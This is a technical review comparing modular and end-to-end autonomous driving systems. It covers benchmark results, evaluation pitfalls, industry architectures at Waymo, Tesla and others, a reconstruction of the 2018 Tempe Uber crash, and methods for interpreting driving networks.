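Hu and colleagues trained tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then all stages together for another 20. This was more stable than training everything from the start. They also trained versions with some of the stages missing and compared the planned paths with recorded human driving on nuScenes, a public dataset:

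| Version | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared image features, separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning only, no intermediate tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion forecasts and planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All stages, including occupancy | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The version without intermediate stages did worse than the full model on both measures, so the benefit in this experiment came from connecting the stages through queries, not from removing them. None of the four versions is a classical pipeline of independently trained modules, so the table does not measure the gain over that design. UniAD, which was trained for planning, also scored lower on tracking than a specialised tracker (0.359 against 0.378).

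Later work weakens the claim that planning needs every stage. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), which draws on earlier ablation studies and uses UniAD as its case, planning is more sensitive to some upstream modules than to others, and developers can cut some without losing closed-loop performance. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) goes further and uses perception modules only as teachers during training, so the finished models run without them. A segmentation module helps the network ignore background irrelevant to driving, and an object detector helps it recognise scenes with similar traffic and routes as alike. With this training, six end-to-end models drove better in unfamiliar conditions.

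### How a vision-language-action model plans

*Alpamayo-R1*, a 2025 model from NVIDIA, replaces the chain of stages with a language model and a separate network that generates the path. An image encoder turns each 448-by-280-pixel camera image into 160 tokens, which are lists of numbers that the language model processes like words. Seven cameras produce 1,120 tokens per time step. An optional encoder saves computing time by merging the camera images into one three-dimensional representation of 288 tokens.

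The language model reads these tokens, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a text instruction, then writes its reasoning. To train this step, annotators labeled video clips with at most one speed decision and one steering decision, each from a fixed list, and named only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. For the pedestrian in the road, the speed decision would be to yield and the cause would be the person crossing. NVIDIA introduced these rules because earlier datasets contained vague advice, such as to be cautious, or explanations that cited events after the action.

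A smaller network, the action expert, then plans the path through a method called flow matching. It starts with random values for 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature and moves them in ten steps towards a plausible plan, based on the images, the car's motion and the written reasoning. For example, if the human driver braked at −2.2 m/s² and the random starting value is 0.8, the network should learn the difference, −3.0. Each of the ten steps adds a tenth of that, so the value ends at −2.2. As in *AutoE2E*, a motion formula then converts the accelerations and curvatures into the path.

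Even in this model, not every gradient flows through the whole system, because NVIDIA blocks the action expert's loss from changing the language model. Instead, the language model learns to drive by also writing each path as 128 tokens during training, and errors in these tokens adjust its parameters. In a final stage, reinforcement learning rewards good reasoning, agreement between the text and the action, and good trajectories.

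Compared with a version that outputs only trajectories, the full model improved planning accuracy by up to 12 per cent in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. It responds in 99 milliseconds, in which time a car at 10 metres per second travels about one metre. Both models are end-to-end, so the comparison measures what the reasoning adds. It does not show whether the reasoning text reports the real cause of an action.

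Latent interfaces can also lose information. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most end-to-end models compress the sensor data into a small set of features and pass these to a separate planner, which cannot retrieve details from the original images. A pedestrian's gaze can be lost this way, just as it is in an object list, but an engineer would find the loss harder to notice.

### Why good scores on recorded drives can mislead

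UniAD's published planning results were open-loop. Its planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's, half the distance for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based model. In January 2024, *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in closed loop.

A model can score well on open-loop tests without seeing the road, by predicting that the car will continue its current motion. In most recorded clips, the human driver keeps roughly the same speed and direction for the next three seconds. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists published results that show this effect. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion and no camera images, was on average 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD.

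Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deviates by 0.4 metres on 999 ordinary clips and fails to brake for a pedestrian on one. After three seconds, a human driver braking at 2.2 m/s² from 10 m/s has travelled 20.1 metres, and the model's car has travelled 30. This 9.9-metre error raises the average over all 1,000 clips by less than one centimetre. The test also never exposes the model to the results of its own mistakes, because each new image comes from the position the human driver reached.

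Even the collision rate can depend on details of the test. *Look* compared a rule-based planner with UniAD's learned planner on the same recordings. When the test used the car's exact outline, the rule-based planner had a collision rate of 0.14 per cent, against 0.53 per cent for UniAD's planner. Under UniAD's own coarser test, the rates were 0.75 and 0.28 per cent, mostly because that test misplaced the car in two scenes where it was standing still.

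NAVSIM is a compromise between recorded and simulated driving. It takes one plan from the model, moves the car along that plan for four seconds among recorded road users and scores the result (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, *Comfortably Stuck*, 2026). A second version also starts the car from shifted positions to test how the model recovers. Both versions measure outcomes such as collisions more directly than distance from the human path does, but neither lets the model revise its plan.

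### Rule-based planners on nuPlan

nuPlan is a closed-loop benchmark for planners alone. It supplies the true positions of all objects and a detailed map, so it compares learned with hand-written planning but cannot measure what a system loses between its sensors and its planner.

A rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, won the nuPlan challenge in 2023. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), it assumes that other road users keep a constant speed for four seconds, generates 15 candidate paths with different target speeds, scores them on traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. *Mosaic* (2026) adds that PDM-Closed led the closed-loop ranking when it appeared but did very poorly in open-loop tests, which measure similarity to human driving.

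The scores below are from Look's comparison. Val14 contains a broad mix of scenes, and Test14-hard consists of scenes that are difficult for PDM-Closed. In both sets, the other road users react to the car.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best planner on nuPlan | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned (reinforcement learning) | 90.6 | not reported |
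| Diffusion Planner | Learned (imitation) | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

FlowDrive\* has overtaken PDM-Closed in this table, but it combines learning with rules. *Mosaic* names it as the best open-source planner on nuPlan in 2026, and *FlowDrive* (2025) classifies it as a hybrid too. Purely rule-based planners have also improved. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a new one that clearly beats both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

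Part of the early advantage came from the benchmark. PDM-Closed scores its candidates with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, as Look notes. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple simulated road users with more realistic ones, the scores of rule-based and hybrid planners fell. PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes. In unusual situations, though, purely learned planners have not been clearly better. On the interPlan test, *FlowDrive* reports 41.2 for PDM-Closed and 24.7 for Diffusion Planner. *G2DP* (2026) reports that Diffusion Planner scored 26.2 in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians and 52.9 over its full set of scenarios. Flow Planner, a newer learned planner, scored 43.6 with jaywalkers.

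### Driving from camera images on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive tests the whole path from sensors to driving. It has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation, and the simulator renders new sensor data each time the car moves. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the test software did some of the driving itself.

Models usually output waypoints, which the benchmark's standard controller converts into steering. The controller also calculates the angle towards the next marker on the route, and uses it instead of the model's angle whenever it is smaller or the car has strayed too far. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the model's steering in more than half of all frames. On a subset of ten routes, switching off this override reduced UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 and its success rate from 30 per cent to zero. The score of VAD, a similar model,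 barely changed (52.4 before, 52.5 after). A dummy driver that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the markers scored 48.6.

The route markers were a second problem. In the training data, the next marker was about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test UniAD's markers were at a median distance of 65 metres. With more suitable markers, UniAD recovered to 26.1 and VAD rose to 59.3. The benchmark's comfort score was also misleading, because it mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, comfort score and standstill time had a correlation of 0.97, so cars that got stuck scored well on comfort.

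Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then ran eight models on all 220 routes, with both corrections for UniAD and VAD:

| Model | Input and method | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Sensors, learned | 37.6 | 11% |
| VAD | Sensors, learned | 46.2 | 18% |
| Orion | Sensors, learned, with a language model | 75.3 | 51% |
| CaRL | True simulator state, learned | 81.8 | 57% |
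| SparseDriveV2 | Sensors, learned | 87.2 | 70% |
| SimLingo | Sensors, learned, with a language model | 87.7 | 71% |
| TFv6 | Sensors, learned | 94.5 | 86% |
| PDM-Lite | True simulator state, rules | 96.6 | 91% |

After these corrections, UniAD no longer looks like a strong closed-loop driver, but newer end-to-end policies do far better. The best of them, TFv6, comes within about two points of PDM-Lite, although TFv6 has to interpret sensor data and PDM-Lite receives the exact state of the simulation. PDM-Lite's first place is therefore limited evidence about modular systems, because a real one would have to rely on an imperfect detector. The table includes no classical pipeline with its own perception. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the route markers also suited the other six models, so small differences between those six are weak evidence of which drives better.

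### Replacing only the planner

Look ran the most direct test of a learned planner against hand-written ones on realistic perception. He replaced only the final planner of a trained UniAD model, testing sixteen textbook planners that covered every combination of four ways to find a path and four ways to choose speed and position along it. These planners used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road areas, received no detailed map, and sent six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

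The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds extra cars. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. The best of the sixteen rule-based textbook planners scored 41.8, with settings that Look had tuned on a different dataset. It searched for a path that the car could physically follow and then optimised the motion. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner, and seven scored lower.

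The best textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner with stationary cars, hitting them in 13 of 80 scenarios instead of 31. When another car deliberately steered towards the test car, the two planners scored about the same, because the textbook planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the move. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, since UniAD's road areas often missed the branch it needed to take. In both cases, the textbook planner could not correct errors in the interface it relied on.

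Across all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the results in Look do not show whether perception or planning was responsible.

This result goes against the usual argument for removing interfaces. The learned planner had access to UniAD's latent queries, yet a planner that used ordinary objects and forecasts drove better, so lost information was probably not UniAD's main problem. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues independently reached a similar view, observing that UniAD perceives and predicts well but that its planner makes little use of this. The textbook planners still benefited from perception that Hu and colleagues had trained jointly with planning, so the experiment is not evidence against joint training.

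It also covers only one end-to-end model, which is old. On the same 436 scenarios, the 2026 learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9, ahead of all sixteen textbook planners. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, and it inserts only cars, so the test did not include the pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

### Reviews and road data

Kapse's October 2026 comparison of modular and end-to-end systems reviews existing literature and reports no new driving tests. Its table lists UniAD's distance from recorded human paths, the kilometres that Baidu's Apollo cars have driven, and the scores of other systems in CARLA. Kapse warns that these figures are not comparable across rows.

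The review's own contribution is twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing an architecture, such as whether the law requires traceable decisions or whether a large labeled dataset exists. Kapse applied them to ten published systems and counts seven recommendations as correct. Four of these match the system's actual architecture. The other three, including the one for UniAD, are partial matches, in which Kapse's questions led to a hybrid recommendation but the developers had built an end-to-end policy with auxiliary perception tasks. The exercise tests whether the questions reproduce developers' past choices, not whether those choices led to better driving.

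Comparing fleets on public roads doesn't isolate the effect of software architecture, because the fleets differ in many other ways. Nebot and Berrio Perez compare the robotaxi services that Waymo and Tesla started in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and the company began in a small mapped-out area that it expanded in stages. Tesla's cars use only cameras and one end-to-end policy, and the service started with a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote monitoring. Even if the two fleets had reliably different crash rates, the cause could be the lidar, the choice of streets or the person in the passenger seat.

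## Which architectures do developers use now, and why do some keep modular stacks?

Waymo's and Tesla's own statements from 2025 and 2026 describe architectures that differ less sharply than the companies' sensors do. Many people assume a wider gap, with hand-written modules at Waymo and one neural network at Tesla. Most other developers have chosen designs somewhere in between.

### Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with three parts. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and outputs a list of objects and latent representations. The Driving VLM, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside it is clear. The World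 Decoder uses the output of the encoder and the VLM to predict how other road users will move and to generate trajectories for the car.

In training, errors in the final output adjust all three parts of Waymo's model, so it is a modular end-to-end model, like UniAD. Because the encoder also outputs readable objects, an engineer could still check them for the pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The complete model is too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller models with the same structure to imitate it. A separate validation layer in the car checks each trajectory. The slides *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show the same three parts.

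Before Waymo published this description, outsiders had to guess whether it had switched to end-to-end learning. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* reports that Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University had heard speculation about a switch, and that Missy Cummings of George Mason University suspected that such a switch explained videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic. Waymo has since confirmed that it trains end to end, but this does not establish what caused the turns. Outsiders are still guessing about other details. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests, based on an earlier Waymo research paper, that the encoder represents each object as a learned list of numbers, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head and arms.

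### Tesla and Wayve

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of C++ code in 2024 with a single network that turns camera images into vehicle controls. Version 14 is about 30 times larger and also takes in sound, so it can respond to sirens. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention reports that it routes each situation to specialised sub-networks, but treat this as a possibility. According to Tesla's update for the second quarter of 2026, its robotaxi service was live in seven major US metropolitan areas.

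Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also describes its system as one model for the whole driving task. But its published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI found no explanation of how it works. Ullrich and colleagues class both Tesla and Wayve as modular end-to-end, which conflicts with the companies' emphasis on a single network. Understanding AI suspects that both companies play down their systems' internal structure because a radically simple design appeals to investors. Outsiders can't determine that structure without access to the networks.

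### Suppliers and carmakers

NVIDIA combines modular and end-to-end designs in one car. At a conference in September 2026, its product director Matt Cragun described a "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" that each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer that chooses between them. This account comes from a sponsored Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). NVIDIA compresses the largest model in its Alpamayo series, Alpamayo 2 Super, from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in vehicles. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar pairing in NVIDIA's work with Mercedes-Benz, in which the car falls back on the classical stack when confidence in the learned policy drops.

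In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes a shared encoder for all sensors, decoders that output readable tracks and maps, and a trajectory generator that uses both the readable and the latent data. Guardrails then check the trajectory against physics and the drivable area. GM plans to base its whole range on this one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars. Agarwal sets out a strategy and does not name a car that already runs the full design.

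Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, argued in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* that a driving system must perform well and also be transparent and controllable, and questioned whether a single network was necessary. By 2025 it was advertising a "compound AI system" with end-to-end perception, according to a forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*. Its writer infers that Mobileye kept its modular architecture and rebuilt some modules as end-to-end networks. If so, Mobileye and GM use "compound AI" to mean different things, because GM also trains its encoder on errors in the final trajectory.

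The German supplier Bosch keeps separate perception, fusion and planning blocks. Its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, told an industry conference in 2025 that developers can train these blocks together and let the interfaces adapt. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how readable those interfaces remain.

The evidence for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto is second-hand. The Signal Path's *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines*, an analysis by a former perception lead at the carmaker Rivian, reports that Li Auto has put into production a vision-language-action model that combines its previously separate end-to-end policy and vision-language model.

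| Developer | Design | Basis for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three parts trained together, readable objects, separate validation layer | Company's own posts, 2025 and 2026 |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to controls | Company statements and academic review |
| Wayve | One model, with a "safety expert" of unknown design | Company statements and independent reporting |
| NVIDIA | Classical and learned stacks side by side | Company talk, sponsored report |
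| GM | Shared encoder, readable tracks and maps, guardrails | Company's own article, a strategy |
| Mobileye | Modules, some of them end-to-end networks | Company wording plus an outsider's inference |
| Li Auto | One vision-language-action model | Second-hand report |
| Autoware | Rule-based modules by default, learned planner optional | Public documentation and code |

### How Autoware plans to replace its modules

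In its roadmap, the Autoware Foundation plans to move Autoware from the rule-based stack to learned driving in four steps. It chose this gradual route so that it can test each learned part when adding it and avoid breaking the existing system.

1. **Learned planner.** A network replaces the planning rules but still receives readable objects, traffic lights and the car's position on a detailed map. It can learn merging and giving way from human drivers, and training data from different cities can teach it local habits, which differ greatly between London and Mumbai. The optional Diffusion Planner in Autoware 2.0.0 is at this stage.
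2. **Learned perception and planning.** Developers can now train the whole system end to end, but an interface between perception and planning remains, so engineers can inspect what passes between them. One version keeps the detailed map, which makes it more robust. The other uses an ordinary two-dimensional map, which lets the car drive in more places. Autoware 2.0.0 has no complete stack of this kind, although many of its detectors are already neural networks.
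3. **One driving network.** Perception and planning merge, and the network no longer reports lanes or traffic lights. Several such models exist as separate projects outside the 2.0.0 release. The Foundation warns that a network trained only to imitate people may also learn to drive through stop signs.
4. **Network plus safety modules.** Dedicated perception modules, which can use lidar and radar, run beside the driving network, and a "safety guardian" compares their findings with its plan. Autoware 2.0.0 lacks this step too. A library that rejects unsafe trajectories exists in the wider project, but the release does not launch it.

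In the pedestrian scene, the person would appear in the object list after steps 1 and 2, be encoded only in latent numbers at step 3, and appear again at step 4 in the output of a safety module. So even a project that aims for end-to-end driving plans to bring back separate modules. The software packaging need not change between steps, as VAD on ROS 2 shows.

### Business reasons for keeping modules

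Engineers who prefer modules claim that they can audit a decision stage by stage, replace one part without redoing the rest, and show separately that each function is safe. All three claims need testing. Some developers also keep modular stacks for reasons of money, contracts and staff.

Modules let a buyer mix vendors. In OpenAutonomy's *The Modular vs. End-to-End Debate*, which argues for modular systems in mining, a mine operator buys perception from one company, planning from another and fleet management from a third. With a single end-to-end model, changing vendor means replacing the whole system. Carmakers can still avoid depending on one supplier by buying complete systems from competing suppliers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz, which works with NVIDIA, also signed a production agreement for Wayve's software.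 Wayve's system is due in Mercedes cars within two years. This lets the carmaker choose between whole systems, but not combine the best parts of each.

Agarwal lists low data requirements as a strength of modular systems, even though GM has chosen another design. This matters for small fleets such as those in mines, which have dozens or hundreds of trucks and can't collect data on the scale that Tesla can with millions of cars. Mine trucks also follow dispatched routes among known vehicles, so a learned planner would have fewer unexpected situations to handle. OpenAutonomy estimates that classical planning covers at least 99 per cent of situations in a mine, but offers no measurements. A small operator could instead adapt a model that someone else has trained, and NVIDIA offers its simulator and training tools free for commercial use. However, a model trained on city streets may need a lot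 of new data before it can drive a haul truck.

A planner that reads a list of objects can be reused in a van and a small car with different cameras, as long as both vehicles produce the same kind of list. A network that plans straight from images has to adapt to each new camera layout, and Ullrich and colleagues expect developers to fine-tune learned models for each manufacturer's sensors. End-to-end developers argue the opposite. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it spreads the cost of one large model over all its customers. GM's plan for one system across its range follows the same logic. Reuse therefore favours modules mainly for companies that cannot afford to train or license a large general model.

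A carmaker that has already paid for a certified AUTOSAR Adaptive platform has good reason to keep it, and with it the service-oriented packaging. But the certificate does not cover the driving software, so the carmaker can run either one large network or eighty modules on the platform. The carmaker's testing procedures are a better reason to keep the driving software modular. Agarwal notes that traditional verification methods are harder to apply to a pure end-to-end policy.

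Some developers keep modular stacks because rebuilding them is risky. The Signal Path, written by a former Rivian engineer, reports that the company's second-generation system was already complex to build with modules, and that going straight to end-to-end would have risked long delays and investors' confidence. Rivian has since published a roadmap built on an end-to-end model, so these risks delayed the change but did not prevent it. Companies also organise their staff around their software. The same engineer argues that a company with separate perception and planning groups will tend to build separate perception and planning modules, whether or not it intends to.

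A developer that rebuilds its system can also lose the use of its safety record. Koopman argues that a Waymo robotaxi with an end-to-end system would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim to carry over safety data from the old system is suspect. His argument applies most strongly to a complete replacement. A company that changes one module at a time still has to ask how much of its earlier mileage counts as evidence, but it can compare the old and new versions under similar conditions.

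### The case against many modules

Waymo, which has long experience with modular systems, now prefers a few large models, in which training data rather than engineers' assumptions determine which details matter. In the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai recalls that early developers used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. He calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says that it becomes "unmaintainable at scale".

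The same article rejects a single network that goes from pixels to steering because people can't easily understand its decisions, and calls Waymo's separate validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov said in an interview that using a few large components simplifies development, but that there is no consensus yet on whether there should be only one. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

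In an October 2025 post, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. But he argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined" and that engineers cannot write down human values as rules. His example is a large puddle in the car's lane. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous but is the better choice here because the driver can see that no car is coming. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, qwagrox replies that a network might learn only to steer around dark, shiny patches, and then swerve for a sheet of black plastic.

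The puddle example shows a weakness of hand-written rules more than of modules. An Autoware system at step 1 could learn the same trade-off from human driving if its perception module reported the puddle and how far the car could see. Elluswamy's objection to interfaces still holds, because the planner receives information about a puddle or a pedestrian's gaze only if someone has included it in the message format.

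End-to-end learning also saves money early on. Koopman expects companies to need fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules, and thinks the first 90 per cent of building a robotaxi takes much less work this way. He considers this attraction dangerous because the remaining cases decide whether the car is safe. All the developers quoted here are defending products they sell, so their reasons are better evidence of why they chose an architecture than of whether the choice was right.

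### Which design dominates?

Reviews from 2026 disagree about whether modular stacks still dominate. Ullrich and colleagues wrote in January that they are "still predominantly deployed", and Kapse wrote in October that the modular approach has become widespread across industry. Nebot and Berrio Perez argued in March that end-to-end learning is displacing modular pipelines as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy.

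Ullrich and colleagues support their January statement with old safety reports from Uber's self-driving unit (2020), Motional (2021) and Waymo (2021). For their related claim that developers mostly manage complexity with modular, service-oriented software, they cite, among others, a 2016 paper on ROS and a 2017 paper on service-orientation in cars. Both papers are about how engineers package software, so they offer little evidence about how much of the driving one network learns. Ullrich and colleagues submitted their article on 1 December 2025, and Waymo published its account of end-to-end training that same month, so Waymo is no longer evidence for the January statement. Motional says its engineers have since worked with MIT on making black-box networks easier to interpret, but this does not show what software its cars run.

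Developers' recent statements suggest that new designs are changing. Waymo, GM and Bosch describe components that they can train together, Tesla and Wayve describe one network, and NVIDIA runs a learned stack beside a classical one. Autoware's default configuration is still purely classical, and purely classical systems also remain in mining, where OpenAutonomy names Caterpillar's and Komatsu's haulage systems as examples. These companies are not a representative sample, because those with new AI systems have more reason to publicise them. None of these sources gives figures for cars on the road by architecture. Modular software may well still run in most vehicles with driver assistance, since carmakers keep older systems in use for years, but the references in Ullrich and colleagues do not establish this.

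McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* observes that developers who have moved to end-to-end training have not agreed on a design. One common choice is a modular end-to-end model whose parts developers pretrain separately. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes combining this approach with service-oriented software, which it describes as the industry's aim. A carmaker could then update its software as separate services while training the driving functions together, though changing one service might mean retraining the others.

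## Can engineers find out why the car did what it did?

Engineers can audit a modular system stage by stage by replaying recorded data. The car saves the messages its modules exchange, for example with the recording tool in ROS 2. After an incident, an engineer runs the saved sensor data through the software again and compares each module's output, in order, with what was really there, as established from a separate source such as video or measurements at the scene. The first wrong output is the first possible cause to test. The engineer replaces it with the correct value, reruns the later modules and checks whether the car now behaves well. If it does, the incident depended on that error; otherwise, a later module is also at fault.

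### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had Uber play back the recorded data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses it to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

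Uber's perception software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could still predict a crossing if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

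| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
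| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registers an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The first wrong output was the label "vehicle", 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never labeled her a pedestrian. But a wrong label need not cause a crash, because a car should also stop for a bicycle crossing its lane. The more serious error was the predicted path, which did not enter the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact.

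Based on the logged speeds, the car could have stopped within its own braking limits if the software had predicted her crossing 2.5 seconds before impact. At that moment, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s) and was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so a full stop would have taken about 42 metres.

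At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at once under the same limits would have reduced its speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, and it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. So the one-second pause, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, made little difference by itself, and the braking limits mattered more. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving, and found that it would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle, she had enough time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors were perfect and that she walked at a steady speed in a straight line.

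Uber ran its own test of the correction by simulating the crash with software from September 2018. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer paused before braking. In the simulation, it labeled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Because Uber changed several things at once, the test shows that the new version would have prevented the crash but not which changes were necessary.

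### What the recordings could not explain

The Tempe log is unusually good, and Guan and colleagues are right that modular systems have a "relatively interpretable failure surface". But the log shows that the label switched back and forth several times in about a second, without showing why. If a neural network assigns the labels, an engineer who opens that module will find the same unreadable numbers as in an end-to-end policy. In that case, replay usefully narrows the search to one module but doesn't explain the module's output.

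The fault also lay in how the rules combined. It is reasonable to assume that an unidentified object is stationary, and defensible to discard an object's history when the software reclassifies it. Together, these rules meant that the software detected the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

This kind of fault becomes harder to find when modules influence each other in both directions. Ullrich and colleagues warn that circular reasoning between such modules can lead to undesirable behaviour even when every value they exchange is permissible. For example, the planning module might stop the car because the prediction module predicts that a pedestrian will cross, while the prediction module predicts this because the car has stopped. The pedestrian is actually waiting for a bus. The object list is accurate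 and both modules follow their rules, so the engineer has no obvious place to start.

The order of events can also be unclear. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car began slowing down before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Although investigators found the software fault, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, because she had been looking towards her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down.

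### Reading objects and attention out of a network

Replaying sensor data through an end-to-end policy returns only the planned path, so engineers need other tools to find out what in the data influenced it.

A modular end-to-end model such as UniAD offers the closest equivalent to a message log, because engineers can decode its internal queries into boxes and forecasts. A decoded box shows that the network has information about an object, but not that the planner used it. In some of Look's tests, UniAD hit a car even though a textbook planner completed the route using the same detected objects. An investigator who decoded the boxes after such a collision might find the other car correctly listed and still not know why UniAD drove into it.

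An attention map highlights the parts of an image to which the network gave the most weight. It is simple to produce but easily misread, because a highlighted region may have little effect on the network's output. Engineers can test a region by blanking it out and seeing whether the output changes. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Jinkyu Kim and John Canny ran this test on a steering network. They found that some highlighted regions influenced the steering and others were spurious, and they removed the spurious ones from the map. An attention map that has not been tested this way is weak evidence in an investigation.

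### Making the planner use named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried to make the explanation part of how the car decides. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) puts a classifier in the middle of a learned planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that the classifier translates the planner's internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then has to choose the car's path based on these concepts. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million labeled scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

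*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which Motional's car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Removing the cone gave good evidence against the operator's explanation. It gave less direct evidence for CW-Net's explanation, because the researchers could not test that one by removing the supposed cause.

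In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist, but CW-Net indicated that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over. Tomov adds that the car as a whole had detected the cyclist correctly. A log of detected objects would therefore have pointed to the wrong explanation, much like the decoded boxes in UniAD.

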